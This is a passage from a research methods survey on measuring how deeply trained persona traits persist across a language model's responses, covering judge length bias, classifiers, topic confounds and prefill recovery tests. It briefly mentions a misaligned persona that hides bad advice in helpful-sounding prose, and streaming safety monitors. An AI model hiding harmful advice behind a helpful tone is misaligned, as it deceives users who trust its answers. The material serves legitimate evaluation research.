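The averaging and accumulation examples assume that judges follow a simple rule. Real judges may also score a response higher or lower because of its length, and recent measurements of the size of this effect differ.

Mikhailov, Ahmad and colleagues (2026), in *PRIMEAPE*, had human annotators and twelve judge models compare 2,205 pairs of responses in seven languages. The judges picked the longer response 64.9% of the time and the humans 60.2%. On overall quality, the judges' preference for the longer response was 0.2 points below the humans' when the lengths differed by less than a quarter, and 9.1 points above it when one response was at least twice as long. Cumulative prefixes quickly reach that ratio, since a response cut at token 100 is twice as long as the same response cut at token 50. Of the five criteria, the judges' preference for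 longer responses exceeded the humans' most on naturalness (which response seemed more human-like), by 6.5 points. Naturalness is probably the criterion closest to a character trait. But the longer responses also had different content, so the study doesn't isolate the effect of length.

Soumik (2026), in *Judging the Judges*, tried to hold the content fixed. Each of 50 pairs consisted of an answer and an expanded version about 2.8 times as long, and an unbiased judge should have called a tie. Subtracting the share of verdicts for the shorter text from the share for the longer one gives a score between −1 and 1:

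| Judge | Preference for the longer text |
|---|---|
| Claude Sonnet 4 | −0.12 |
| GPT-4o | −0.04 |
| Gemini 2.5 Flash | +0.24 |
| Gemini 2.5 Pro | +0.40 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | +0.44 |

Length alone might raise a cumulative curve when Llama is the judge and lower it slightly when Claude Sonnet 4 is the judge.

Other results are more reassuring. *Reliability without Validity* (2026) reports a length bias below 0.011 for all 21 judges it tested on MT-Bench, a set of chat questions, though it warns against assuming the same for other tasks or scoring instructions. In *Measuring What Matters -- or What's Convenient?* (2026), meaningless padding barely affected a scorer based on a language model, and duplicated text generally lowered its scores. In *BabelJudge*, KC (2026) padded good answers with repeated sentences and asked a small Qwen model which version was better. The model chose the padded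 version in 3 of 40 English judgments and 10 of 40 Hindi ones.

Padding with repetition is easy to spot, which may be why judges don't reward it. The extra text in a longer prefix is ordinary writing, closer to Soumik's expansions. Nearly all these studies asked about quality, and a judge that doesn't reward length when rating helpfulness could still do so when rating warmth. Results vary enough between judges and tasks that a researcher has to test the chosen judge on the specific trait question.

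Cutting a text off can itself affect a judge's score. Soumik also gave five judges 25 pairs of a complete answer and a truncated one, and each judge preferred the complete answer in 88% to 100% of cases. That preference is right when judging quality, but truncation alone should not change a trait score, since half a sarcastic answer may be just as sarcastic as the whole. A trait judge may still mark unfinished text down somewhat.

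*Scoring-Rule Sensitivity in LLM Evaluation* (2026) reports an unplanned test of truncation. The evaluation software had been cutting answers to 500 characters and reference answers to 300 before passing them to the judge. When the researchers removed the limits and judged 449 affected cases again, 52 verdicts changed, 19 to correct and 33 to incorrect. Some of these changes may be ordinary inconsistency between two runs, but verdicts changed in both directions, so a researcher can't correct for truncation by adding a fixed number of points to every truncated text's score.

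How judges score truncated responses may depend on what they are asked to rate. *Screening LLM Judges Without Ground Truth* (DeShong, Kannan and colleagues, 2026) had five judges score feedback for dental hygiene students, including 35 responses that had hit the length limit and 365 that had not. Every judge scored the truncated responses lower for following instructions, by between 0.17 and 0.68 on a scale from 0 to 1. GPT-6.1 Sol rated the truncated responses slightly higher for completeness than the untruncated ones, probably because they were very long. The limit was about three times the typical length, and most of the truncated responses had given their feedback and then run on into repetition or unrelated material, so the low scores reflect the rambling at least as much as the cut.

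The last point on a cumulative curve is usually the only complete text, so a jump there may occur because the judge scores complete texts higher. Cutting at the ends of sentences reduces this problem a little. The researcher can also tell the judge that every text is an excerpt, including the complete ones, and ask it to rate only what is there.

### Whether length is a confound or part of the trait

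A trained persona may write longer answers than the original model and also score higher for warmth. Whether a researcher should then control for length depends on what made the answers longer.

A confound is an outside factor that affects both the supposed cause and the result. If the researcher had given the warm model open-ended questions and the original model yes-or-no questions, length would partly reflect the questions, and correcting for it would make sense. When both models answer the same questions and the persona makes the answers longer, length is a mediator, a step between cause and result. A warm model may well write more because it asks how the user is doing and adds encouragement, so removing the effect of length would remove some of the warmth.

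Ji and colleagues make this argument for personas assigned in the prompt. They gave eight models the same tasks with and without a persona, such as cardiologist or data scientist, and the persona made the responses longer. For the Qwen models, whose responses lengthened most, they then estimated the persona's effect on a five-point scale in three ways. The first estimate used all pairs of responses. The second used only pairs in which the response with the persona was 0.8 to 1.2 times as long as the one without. The third used regression to adjust for the difference in log length.

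| Quality scored | All pairs | Similar lengths only | Adjusted by regression |
|---|---|---|---|
| Expert depth | +0.965 | +0.459 | +0.357 |
| Complete procedures | +0.687 | +0.225 | +0.205 |
| Avoiding unsupported specifics | −0.06 | +0.05 | −0.009 |

After adjusting for answer length, expert depth keeps more than a third of its gain, so longer answers can't account for all of it. The small loss on unsupported specifics disappears, but Ji and colleagues don't conclude that it was unreal. They think the persona leads the model to elaborate, which gives it more chances to invent details. A user who reads the long answer still sees those extra inventions.

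Whether to control for length when measuring token depth depends on the question. A study of how warm the model's answers are should not control for length, but a study of whether its sentences are warmer than the original model's should compare texts of equal length. A study can report both comparisons, since neither is a correction of the other.

Extra length can raise a warmth score because the additional sentences are warm or because the judge is biased toward long texts. Only the bias is measurement error, but length matching and regression remove both effects. So when an effect shrinks after length matching, a researcher can't tell how much of the lost part was real.

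Matching by length also selects unusual cases. If a talkative persona normally writes twice as much as the original model, the pairs of similar length may come from simple questions, or from answers in which the persona was weak. The matched result may not hold for other responses.

Estimating a length effect and subtracting it has similar limits. Zhao, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *An evidence-traceable benchmark of clinical reasoning in large language models*, asked two models for concise, default or detailed answers to medical cases in Chinese. Checklist scores, which have a maximum of 1, rose by 0.058 for every additional 1,000 characters. But asking for more detail also changes the content of an answer, and the researchers state that the slope combines the effects of length and content. When they used the slope to adjust the scores of ten models, the ranking stayed the same on one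 set of cases and changed modestly on another. The adjustment is therefore useful for checking whether a conclusion is fragile, but not for producing corrected scores.

### Removing the false slopes

Scoring segments of fixed length addresses several of these problems. If every segment has about 50 tokens, the judge gets the same amount of text at every position, so accumulation, rising reliability and a bias toward long texts affect all positions about equally. The score also no longer averages in earlier text. Shorter segments left over at the end should go into a separate group, because a 12-token sign-off isn't comparable with a 50-token segment.

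Short segments can be hard to score because sarcasm often depends on what came before. "How delightfully meta!" could pass for sincere enthusiasm on its own. The researcher can show the judge the preceding text and ask for a score of the marked segment only. The earlier text may then influence the score, so part of the study is worth repeating with the segments alone. If a slope appears only when the judge sees the context, it may come from the judge's expectations.

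Cutting both models' responses at the same token counts gives texts of equal length, but they may be at different stages of the answer. At token 100, a nonchalant answer may be ending while a scholarly one is still in its introduction. A second curve, plotting the same scores against the share of the response completed, shows whether a difference between the models depends on this mismatch.

To account for drop-out, the plot should show how many responses reach each position. Keeping only the responses that reach the last cut, as with divergence curves, limits the result to long answers. Drawing a separate curve for each group of responses with similar final lengths includes the short ones. In the earlier drop-out example, this would give a flat line at 80 that stops at token 150 and a flat line at 40 that continues.

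In *The Judge Is Not Impartial*, Ansari, Natarajan and colleagues (2026) tested whether judges favour their own model's work. They generated 1,600 medical conversations of exactly eight turns and cut each one to two, four and six turns. Every conversation therefore appeared at every length, which avoided drop-out and let them compare changes within the same scenario. The judges' tendency to favour their own model didn't clearly change with length. The judges ranked eight conversations of equal length against each other, so a general preference for longer text wouldn't have affected the ranks. The same design suits comparing a trained model with its original at each length, but it can't show how one model's scores change with length, because ranks at different lengths don't share a common scale.

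Shuffling sentences can show how much of a cumulative slope comes from the judge. This control is a proposal for trait studies based on the reasoning about false slopes, not an established method. The researcher randomly reorders the sentences of each complete response, cuts the result at the usual lengths and scores the pieces. Repeating this with several random orders reduces the effect of any one order. Every position in the shuffled text has on average the same mix of sentences, so the model's placement of the trait cannot produce a slope. If the same responses reach every cut and the score still rises with length, the rise comes from how the judge treats longer text.

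Suppose the cumulative score of the original responses rises from 40 at token 50 to 60 at token 200, and that of the shuffled versions rises from 48 to 60. Then 12 of the 20 points come from the judge's response to length. The other 8 come from sentence order, because the openings show less of the trait than the rest.

This calculation requires that disorder alone doesn't change the trait score. Older essay-marking software nearly met that condition. *AES Systems Are Both Overstable And Oversensitive* (2021) found that shuffling an essay's sentences changed the scores of three systems by 10%, 2% and 3%, and about half of the changes were increases. Language models are more sensitive to order. *Coherence-Aware Distributional Evaluation of Open-Ended Text Generation* (2026) reports that a Qwen model's internal representations shifted further as more sentences were shuffled, although the word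 counts stayed the same. KC used shuffled answers as deliberately worse ones when testing a judge.

A judge that gives disordered text lower scores could bias the control. A single sentence can't be out of order, so the penalty would grow with length and lower the shuffled curve. To check for this, the researcher can compare the trait scores of the complete original and shuffled responses, which contain exactly the same sentences. If the scores match, disorder has probably had little effect. If the shuffled version scores lower, the researcher can shuffle blocks of two or three sentences instead, which keeps most jokes with their set-ups.

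It also helps to have the judge score coherence separately from the trait. *Shifting the Gradient* (2026) did this in a study of trait training, and at least 99% of its comparisons between training methods kept their direction after incoherent responses were excluded. Its judges agreed less about coherence than about the traits, so any coherence cutoff should use the same judge's scores throughout. If the trait scores of shuffled texts fall only where coherence falls, the control is measuring the disorder, and its slope shouldn't be subtracted.

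## Classifying the trait at each position and separating it from the topic

A judge scores a trait from a description of it, while a classifier is a model that learns from labelled examples and then gives new text a probability for each label. In a depth study, the examples are segments or prefixes of responses, and the researcher measures how often the classifier can tell the trained model's text from the original model's at each position. If accuracy falls from 90% on opening segments to 65% on late ones, the trait seems to fade, although the classifier may have learned to recognise something else, often the topic.

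The choice of labels can encourage a classifier to rely on something besides the trait. The easiest method is to label each segment by the model that wrote it, but this marks every segment from a sarcastic model as sarcastic, including the plain ones. Suppose 40% of that model's segments are sarcastic, none of the original model's are, and the data contain equal numbers from each. A perfect sarcasm detector would match the labels on all of the original model's segments and 40% of the sarcastic model's, for an accuracy of 0.70. A classifier that reaches 0.85 on these data must be using something besides sarcasm. Having a judge or human readers label each segment for the trait avoids the problem but costs more.

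### Three designs

The simplest design is one classifier trained on segments from all positions in the responses. It applies the same standard throughout, so its outputs for tokens 1–50 and tokens 151–200 are comparable. The training data need equal numbers of segments from both models at each position. If the sarcastic model writes short answers, most late segments will come from the original model, and the classifier can score well by learning what late text looks like. Li, Sheng and colleagues (2025), in *From Judgment to Interference*, checked for a similar shortcut when they built a monitor that stops harmful answers midway. The harmful words in their training data were spread roughly evenly over the responses, so a word's position revealed little about whether it was harmful.

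Training a separate classifier for each position finds whatever signs exist there, which helps if the trait changes form along the response. But each classifier gets only a fraction of the data, and there is no common standard across positions. An accuracy of 0.80 on openings might come from the word "Oh", while the same accuracy on endings might come from a missing offer of further help. Accuracy here measures how easily the two models can be told apart at each position, not how strong the trait is.

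The third design predicts the label of the finished response from a prefix. *FUDGE* (Yang and Klein, 2021) calls such predictors future discriminators and uses them to steer a model's writing towards an attribute such as formality. It turns each training text into many examples, one for each prefix, all carrying the label of the finished text. A formal sentence of ten tokens gives ten examples labelled "formal", the shortest only one token long. The predictor therefore learns which label a beginning tends to lead to. When Yang and Klein steered a model towards the topic of space, it wrote "mysterious ship", although "ship" was not on their list of space words, because words on the list could easily follow that phrase.

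This design can estimate the decision profile with little compute. If a finished response scores 1 for having the trait and 0 for lacking it, the classifier's ideal output after token t is h_t, the expected final score, which equals the probability that the response will end up with the trait. One run of the classifier then replaces the 20 or more continuations that a researcher would otherwise sample at each cut. The training labels have to be final trait scores, and the training responses have to come only from the model under study. If they came from two models, the output would partly depend on which model seemed to have written the prefix. A classifier that misses some of the evidence in a prefix will also tend to understate the size of decisions, so researchers need to check it against sampled continuations at a few cuts.

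Newer safety systems classify text while a model is still writing it. *Qwen3Guard Technical Report* (2025) describes one that labels each token safe, unsafe or potentially controversial. Li and colleagues trained their monitor on labels for both single tokens and whole responses, and it scored above 0.95 (macro F1, a measure that balances missed cases against false alarms) after reading 18% of a response on average. To label the tokens, they had a language model mark the harmful sentences, then labelled the nouns, verbs and adjectives in those sentences as harmful and the function words as harmless. A classifier trained on sarcasm labelled this way would learn the subject matter and miss many of the small words that carry the tone.

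In *NExT-Guard*, Fang, Chen and colleagues (2026) had people mark the first unsafe token in 300 responses. The streaming version of Qwen3Guard and the monitor from Li and colleagues both tended to flag responses before that token, which Fang and colleagues attributed to reliance on keywords. An early flag could also be a correct forecast, since a predictor of the finished text should react before the harm appears. For a trait, the original model's answers to the same prompts help distinguish these two explanations. If predicted sarcasm rises at the same topic words in both the original and the sarcastic model's answers, the predictor is reacting to the topic. That reaction may be a fair forecast of what the sarcastic model will write next, but it doesn't show that the trait is already present.

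### The classifier built for Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues built a persona classifier to check whether their models stayed in character when told to drop it. They fine-tuned ModernBERT-base, a small model that reads a whole text at once, to give a probability for each of their 11 personas. For training data, they generated responses in each persona to 500 prompts from a public dataset, using four methods. These were a system prompt, activation steering (changing the model's internal activations as it writes), the first stage of character training alone, and the full training. This produced 22,000 responses for each of the three base models. They trained a separate classifier for each base model because the same persona came out differently in each.

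All the personas answered the same prompts, so a prompt's topic can't reveal the persona. Using four methods also makes the classifier less likely to depend on the quirks of any one.

Maiya and colleagues built this design for another purpose, and it has two gaps when used to measure depth. First, it has no label for an ordinary assistant, so even a segment that shows no persona gets a persona label. A twelfth label, trained on the original model's answers, would fix this. Second, the test responses answered the same 500 prompts as the training responses, with an instruction added to the test prompts, such as to respond neutrally, so the results don't show how the classifier handles new topics.

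The classifier's most serious limitation is that it was trained on whole responses. Every training example included an opening, so if "Oh man" was enough to identify the nonchalant persona, the classifier may not have learned what that persona's middle paragraphs look like. Li and colleagues found that a ModernBERT harm detector trained on full responses did clearly worse on partial ones. Before using a classifier like this for an expression profile, a researcher should cut held-out responses into segments of the intended length and measure its accuracy for each position and persona. With 11 equally common labels, guessing is right about 9% of the time. If the classifier is near that level on middle segments that human readers can identify, a low score there reflects the classifier's errors rather than the model's behavior. The usual remedy is to retrain the classifier on segments.

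### How much text a classifier needs

Authorship research has measured how recognition depends on text length. *AuthBench* (Huang, Zhang and Cardie, 2026) tested 50 methods on texts in ten languages. Each method had to match a given text to another by the same author among about 21,800 candidates. The table shows how often a text by the same author appeared in the top five.

| Length of text in tokens | 1–10 | 11–100 | 101–500 | Over 500 |
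|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 8B | 13.5% | 20.2% | 43.9% | 54.3% |
| Comparing short letter sequences | 15.7% | 16.4% | 30.0% | 43.7% |

On the shortest texts, the language model did no better than a comparison of letter sequences. A 50-token segment falls in the second column, where the model's advantage was still small. But the columns contain different texts, and Huang and colleagues warn that length is partly tied to genre and language. Cutting the same responses to several lengths tests the effect of length more cleanly.

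In *Frontier models need only one text*, Desai, Bölöni-Turgut and colleagues (2026) found a similar pattern with a much stronger model. Without a list of candidates, Claude Fable 5.2 named the author of 4 of 29 stories under 500 words and 13 of 30 stories over 4,000 words.

The length needed also depends on the number of possible answers. When Huang and colleagues asked only whether two texts had the same author, the best error rate was 10.4% on the shortest texts and 4.8% on the longest. In *Sui Generis* (2024), a study of Latin authors, shortening the fragments from 500 to 250 words generally lowered accuracy, but not when there were only five possible authors. So a classifier that distinguishes a trained model from its original can probably use shorter segments than one that distinguishes 11 personas.

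Errors on short texts can also favour one label. *Why AI-Generated Text Detection Fails* (2026) reports that human texts wrongly flagged as AI-written averaged 221 words, while those correctly identified as human averaged 421. The most common length among the wrongly flagged texts was 34 words. The paper attributes this to a bias towards the "AI" label when there is little evidence, and suggests a minimum text length. A persona classifier with a similar bias would assign its default persona to every short sign-off, and running it on the original model's sign-offs would reveal the bias.

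No single minimum segment length suits every trait. A researcher can cut held-out responses into segments of 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens, plot accuracy against length, and choose the shortest length beyond which accuracy improves little. The researcher should then use that length at every position.

If even this is too long to locate the trait, pooling segments helps. *Foundational Study on Authorship Attribution of Japanese Web Reviews for Actor Analysis* (2026) studied reviews of typically 50 to 60 characters, many full of stock phrases, and proposed bundling several posts by the same author. A depth study can bundle segments from the same position in different responses. If a two-way classifier is right about 60% of the time on single segments and its errors are independent, a majority vote over 25 segments picks the right model 85% of the time. The result describes the model's behaviour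 at that position, not any one response. Errors caused by a shared topic aren't independent, so pooling them makes a wrong answer look more certain.

### How topic can pass for a trait

Whatever their character, responses typically open by greeting the user and restating the question, cover the subject matter in the middle, and end by offering more help. Training can change all of these parts as a side effect. When asked what it most liked to talk about, the original Llama model gave a numbered list with bold headings and closed by inviting the user to pick a topic, while the sarcastic version wrote three paragraphs of prose. A classifier could separate these two answers at almost any position from the formatting alone, so it makes sense to strip the formatting from both before training the classifier.

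Personas also introduce topics that the question didn't raise. When asked about differential geometry, the impulsive persona went on to black holes and machine learning, and a classifier might learn those words instead of the impulsiveness. Topic and trait can also change together in training. *Experiences Build Characters* (Wang, Zhuang and Liu, 2026) found that further training on different subject areas shifted a model's measured personality.

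Sometimes the topic is part of the trait. Maiya and colleagues describe their mathematical persona as fond of maths analogies, so removing the mathematics would also remove much of the trained trait. As with length, whether to control for topic depends on the research question.

It may be impossible to separate the trait from the topic completely. *Explainable Disentangled Representation Learning for Generalizable Authorship Attribution* (2026) notes that a single text encoder usually mixes style with content, and *One-shot Style Transfer LLM log-probabilities for Authorship Attribution and Verification* (2025) treats it as an open question whether they can be separated. The same mixing occurs in a model's internal activations. A realistic aim is to measure how much of a classifier's accuracy the topic could explain.

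### Controls for topic

The trained and untrained models should each answer the same prompts several times. *Attribution Quality in AI-Generated Content* (2025) describes the equivalent in authorship research, where researchers compare comments by different writers within one conversation so that the topic can't be used to identify the writer. Using the same prompts removes differences between the questions, but not the topics that a persona brings up unprompted.

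The test prompts should then cover topics that were absent from training. All segments from one prompt have to go on the same side of the split, or the classifier can recognise an answer from its training data. Separating topics by label is not enough, because topics with different labels can still be similar. In *Addressing Topic Leakage in Cross-Topic Evaluation for Authorship Verification*, Sawatphol, Udomcharoenchaikit and Nutanong (2024) examined fan fiction sorted by its source story, where a random split could put "X-Men: Evolution" in the training data and "X-Men: The Movie" in the test data. Their method represents each topic by the average of its texts' embeddings, which are lists of numbers that summarise meaning. It starts with the topic least similar to the rest, then repeatedly adds the topic with the lowest leakage score, which is its average similarity to the topics already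 chosen multiplied by its highest similarity to any of them. With 70 topics, this reduced the similarity between the closest training and test topics from 0.97 to 0.87.

Even with dissimilar topics, style left a large part of the result unexplained. Sawatphol and colleagues trained a baseline on only content words, masking common words such as "the" and "are". It scored 0.96 with random topics and 0.95 with dissimilar ones, where 0.5 is guessing and 1 is perfect. The best method, which used the unmasked text, reached 0.98. This shows that a method could do nearly as well without the common words, but it doesn't prove that the best method ignored style, because content words can reflect an author's habits as well as the topic.

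A depth study needs such a baseline at every position. It should be the same kind of classifier as the main one, because a weaker kind would exaggerate the margin between them. The researcher also has to decide beforehand which words count as topic. For example, "delightfully" is a content word, but in a sarcastic answer it is part of the manner.

Desai and colleagues measured the role of topic differently, using 34 recent research papers. When they gave Claude Opus 5.5 five keywords about a paper's topic and asked it to name two researchers who work on the problem, it named one of the paper's authors in 12% of cases. With the title and abstract, it did so in 53%. When it read the full text and had to name the author, it did so in 76%. Topic keywords alone explain little of the 76%. But an abstract describes the topic more fully and also contains the authors' own phrasing, so the rise from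 12% to 53% doesn't show which matters more.

Rewriting the text is a more direct test. A language model rewrites each segment to keep its content and remove its manner. If the classifier can still identify which model wrote the original, the content must be enough to identify it. Desai and colleagues had Gemini 4 Argon rewrite human texts this way. Opus 5.5's accuracy at naming the author fell from about 41% to 15% on private peer reviews, but only from 35% to 31% on research papers, so manner seems to have mattered much more for the reviews. In a trait study, both models' segments need rewriting, because if only one model's were rewritten, the classifier might detect the rewriter's style instead. A judge should also confirm that the rewritten text no longer shows the trait.

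Smaller edits can test a single suspected cue. Opus 5.5 sometimes explained that a text must be human because it contained a date from before language models. Desai and colleagues changed every year in 190 documents to 2026, and no more verdicts changed than when they reran the same prompt, so the dates made little difference despite the explanations. Similarly, a researcher who suspects that a persona classifier depends on "Oh" can delete the word and see whether the result holds.

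To test the whole procedure, the researcher shuffles the labels "trained" and "original" at random among the responses, gives all segments of a response the same label, and retrains the classifier. Its accuracy should be about 0.50. If it stays at 0.60, information is leaking from the training data to the test data, most likely because segments of one response are in both. Repeating the shuffle also shows how much accuracy varies by chance. With 200 independent test segments, the standard deviation is 0.035, so an accuracy of 0.55 could easily occur by chance.

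The last control trains a classifier on each position and tests it on all the others. The accuracies below are invented.

| Trained on | Tested on openings | Tested on middles | Tested on endings |
|---|---|---|---|
| Openings | 0.90 | 0.55 | 0.58 |
| Middles | 0.70 | 0.75 | 0.72 |
| Endings | 0.57 | 0.62 | 0.78 |

The classifier trained on openings is the most accurate on its own position and almost useless elsewhere, so it probably relies on greetings or first words. The one trained on middles works about equally well everywhere because it has learned signs of the trait that appear throughout the response, so it is the better choice for comparing positions. Poor transfer to a position doesn't mean the trait is missing there, because the trait may take another form.

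### A falling curve that is no evidence of fading

Suppose a classifier distinguishes a sarcastic model from the original model with the following accuracy, and a second classifier of the same kind is given only the topic words.

| Tokens | Full text | Topic words only | Margin |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1–50 | 0.90 | 0.80 | 0.10 |
| 51–100 | 0.80 | 0.70 | 0.10 |
| 101–150 | 0.72 | 0.62 | 0.10 |
| 151–200 | 0.65 | 0.55 | 0.10 |

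Accuracy in the full-text column falls by 25 points, but accuracy from the topic words falls by the same amount, so the margin between them stays at 0.10. The two models' subject matter becomes more alike as the answers go on, which could account for the whole decline. The fall in full-text accuracy is therefore not evidence that the sarcasm fades, although it would look that way if plotted alone.

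The constant margin doesn't prove that the sarcasm holds steady either, because the same gain in accuracy can remove different shares of the baseline's errors. In the first segment, using the full text halves the errors, from 20% to 10%. In the last, it reduces them by less than a quarter, from 45% to 35%. The comparison is much easier to interpret when the topic baseline's accuracy is near 0.50 at every position. One way to do this is to have a language model paraphrase each sarcastic segment twice, keeping the tone in one version and removing it in the other. The classifier then has to separate two texts with the same content, written by the same model.

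### When to use a classifier instead of a judge

A classifier is most useful when a study has many texts to score. Once trained, a small model such as ModernBERT costs so little per segment that a researcher can score every position of every response. But judges have also become cheap. Desai and colleagues put the cost of GPT-6.1 Sol at $27 per 1,000 documents averaging about 750 words, compared with $376 for Pangram 4.1, a commercial trained detector. At Sol's rate, the 30,000 judgments in the earlier expected-score example would cost about $800, so training a classifier may not be worth the effort for a single study of that size.

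Fixed behaviour is now the stronger reason to use a classifier. With frozen weights, it gives the same text the same score every time, whereas a judge's scores can vary between runs. When Desai and colleagues asked Fable 5.2 five times who had written each of a set of Reddit comments, it gave the same name all five times for only 33% of them, although its overall accuracy stayed between 29.9% and 31.1%. A judge scoring a trait such as sarcasm should vary less, because it isn't choosing among millions of people. A fixed classifier can still be consistently wrong, and one trained on a judge's labels will have learned some of the judge's mistakes.

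Classifiers are poorly suited to traits that show in reasoning or choices more than in wording. Desai and colleagues tested a related distinction with stories that people wrote in their own words from a model's ideas. IdeaLens, a classifier trained to detect AI ideas, recognised 68% of them. Fable 5.2 recognised 98%, but Gemini 4 Argon only 30%, so a judge needs testing on such material too. The misaligned persona from Maiya and colleagues is similar because it hides bad advice in helpful-sounding prose. A reader has to know that the advice is bad to notice the trait, and a small classifier trained on the style of answers to 500 prompts is unlikely to detect that.

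## Testing whether the trait returns after an out-of-character opening

A trait score measures how sarcastic an answer is, but not how the model would have continued after a plain first paragraph. To test this, an experimenter can prefill a plain opening, let the model continue, and score only the continuation.

The questions are harmless, such as what to do about a neighbour's barking dog. The original model's own answer makes a good neutral opening. For a harder test, the opening can show the opposite trait, such as sincere enthusiasm in a study of sarcasm. The experimenter cuts each opening at, say, 10, 25, 50, 100 and 200 tokens, so each longer prefix contains the shorter ones. The trained model and the original model then continue every prefix several times. A judge scores only the first 200 tokens of each continuation, because including the prefix would lower the score even if the model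 turned sarcastic at once.

### The recovery ratio

The original model has to take the same test because a prefix can change its score too. The recovery ratio divides the gap between the two models after a prefix of k tokens by their gap with no prefix:

R(k) = (trained − original, after k tokens) / (trained − original, with no prefix)

Suppose the trained model scores 80 and the original model scores 30 with no prefix, and they score 55 and 25 after 100 neutral tokens. The gap has fallen from 50 to 30, so the ratio is 30/50 = 0.6. The ratio is 1 if the prefix removed none of the effect of training and 0 if it removed all of it. Plotting the ratio against k gives the recovery curve.

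The ratio becomes unreliable when the trait is weak. If each gap has a standard error of 3 points and the errors are independent, gaps of 50 and 30 give a ratio of 0.6 with a standard error of about 0.07. Gaps of 10 and 6 give the same ratio with a standard error of about 0.35. Researchers should therefore publish the gaps along with the ratio.

The two gaps also come from different parts of the answer, because the judge reads tokens 1 to 200 with no prefix and tokens 101 to 300 after a 100-token prefix. If a persona puts most of its sarcasm into the greeting, the gap will be smaller in tokens 101 to 300 whatever the opening was. One check is to have each model continue the first 100 tokens of its own answer. If the gap in tokens 101 to 300 is then 35, the neutral text explains only the drop from 35 to 30, and position explains the rest.

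An average score over 200 tokens can hide a slow return of the trait. A model that writes 100 plain tokens and then becomes fully sarcastic gets about the same score as one that is half as sarcastic throughout. Scoring each 50-token segment of the continuation separately distinguishes the two cases.

The experiment takes fairly little compute. Each model writes five continuations for every combination of 100 questions, five lengths and two kinds of opening, plus five per question with no prefix, which gives 11,000 continuations across the models. At 200 tokens each, that is 2.2 million tokens, less than half of what the earlier expected-score example required.

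### Exchanging the openings

A persona's score can stay high to the end of an answer even if training changed only the opening. This is because the original model might also continue a sarcastic opening, much as Qi and colleagues' base models continued refusals.

The swap test separates the effect of the opening text from the effect of the weights. Each model continues its own opening and the other model's, and the judge again scores only the continuations. The scores below, for two personas, are invented.

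| Opening by | Continuation by | Persona carried mostly by the text | Persona carried mostly by the weights |
|---|---|---|---|
| Trained model | Trained model | 80 | 80 |
| Trained model | Original model | 70 | 35 |
| Original model | Trained model | 40 | 75 |
| Original model | Original model | 30 | 30 |

The top row is what users of the trained model see, and the bottom row is the baseline. When the original model continues the trained model's opening, the score measures how much sarcasm the text alone can sustain. When the trained model continues the original model's opening, the score measures how much sarcasm the trained weights restore. This last case is the recovery experiment with a neutral prefix.

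Both personas score 80 late in their own answers, so an expression profile would make them look equally deep. For the persona that depends mostly on the preceding text, the opening accounts for 40 points of the 50-point gap between the models, and the trained weights account for the other 10. For the other persona, the opening accounts for 5 points and the weights for 45.

The contributions of text and weights don't always add up this neatly. If both mixed combinations scored 35, text and weights would each add 5 points alone but 50 together. Such a model would keep up its sarcasm only after a sarcastic start, and the original model couldn't keep it up even then. If both scored 75, either the text or the weights would be nearly enough. The results should include all four scores, because a single percentage for "text" would hide these cases.

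Khraishi, Zafar and colleagues (2026), in *Evaluating Performance Drift from Model Switching in Multi-Turn LLM Systems*, used the same design for whole conversation turns. Nine models each wrote the early turns of 200 conversations on each of two benchmarks. Each model then wrote the final turn of every conversation, following its own early turns and those of each other model. The scores measured correct answers and instruction following, not traits. On the instruction-following benchmark, changing which model wrote the early turns changed a model's success rate by between −8 and +13 percentage points.

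Khraishi and colleagues then described each change as a sum of two numbers, one for the model that wrote the early turns and one for the model that finished. This explained 70% of the variation on one benchmark and 74% on the other, so the rest depended on the particular pair or on chance. A study of several personas could fit the same formula to see which personas write text that shifts other models' behavior and which models shift easily.

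Models can also be swapped partway through an answer. In *Don't Throw Away Your Pretrained Model* (2025), versions of a model from different stages of training take turns writing segments of one response, with the aim of improving it.

However, the model that continues the text has to read all of it afresh, because a transformer stores intermediate results for every token it reads and reuses them as it writes. *PreFT* (2026) trained small sets of added weights that were active only while the model read the prompt, leaving the original weights to write the answer. With LoRA, a common type of added weights, the effect of training didn't fade over long outputs, although the researchers had expected it to. The model's ability to match requested lengths, relative to ordinary LoRA training, was about the same in long texts as in short ones. An experimenter who swaps the weights but keeps the stored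 results could therefore attribute to the text an effect that came from the trained weights.

### The nearest published experiments

No published study seems to have varied the length of an out-of-character opening and measured a character trait in the continuation. *Stealing Reasoning Traces from Proprietary LLM APIs* (2026) has the closest test of opening length. It varied an opening from 0 to 16 words and measured how much of the source's style the models adopted.

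*Beyond the Opening* (2026) used longer prefixes but measured the length of a model's reasoning. The researchers replaced the first word of the reasoning, kept the rest of the prefix, and let the model continue. On programming problems, replacing "Okay" or "Alright" with "First" shortened the remaining reasoning of a 7-billion-parameter Qwen model by 24% with a 50-token prefix, 16% with 100 tokens and 13% with 150. Replacing it with "To" had an effect of only 3% to 5%. One word can still affect the length of the reasoning 150 tokens later, so a recovery experiment that stopped at k = 20 could miss much of the curve.

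Wang, Mahajan and colleagues (2026), in *Prefill Awareness in Large Language Models*, came closer to testing character by asking models about harmless preferences, such as whether they preferred indie games or blockbusters. They kept the questions that a model answered the same way in seven rewordings, then started the model's answer with 15 to 30 words in favour of the other option. Claude Opus 4.5 usually went along with the opening. In 12% of cases it returned to its original preference but did not identify the opening as inserted when asked afterwards. In 28% it went along with the opening but later identified it as inserted.

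A preference between two options gives a yes-or-no result, and the openings were all about the same length, so the experiment provides at most one point on a curve. It still shows that asking a model whether someone altered its text is a poor substitute for measuring what the model writes next.

Wang and colleagues also ran a check that would be useful in any such experiment. They gave each model three unfinished sentences, such as one that broke off after "I prefer coffee because I", and required it to finish all three without starting again. Only 23 of 75 combinations of model and provider passed. A model that starts a new reply after every prefill would appear to recover perfectly, even though it never continued the text.

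### The tests in Open Character Training

Maiya and colleagues tested whether their models would keep their personas when told to drop them. Each model answered 500 prompts eight times, each time with a different instruction added. The eight instructions contain two kinds of request, although the researchers don't group them.

| Asks for the model's own manner | Asks for a neutral manner |
|---|---|
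| Ignore role-play and answer naturally, true to your real identity | Adopt no conversational style and answer naturally |
| Do not role-play, and answer naturally | Answer as a helpful, honest and harmless AI assistant |
| Answer only in the way that feels most like you | Use a neutral, natural tone and style |
| Ignore earlier instructions about style and answer as you normally would | Try very hard to answer neutrally, in no particular style |

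If training has made the model sarcastic by default, a sarcastic answer follows the instructions in the left column but violates those in the right. Maiya and colleagues averaged the results over all eight instructions, so a high score reflects both a persona that has become the default and one that ignores a clear request. Separate averages for the two columns would be more informative.

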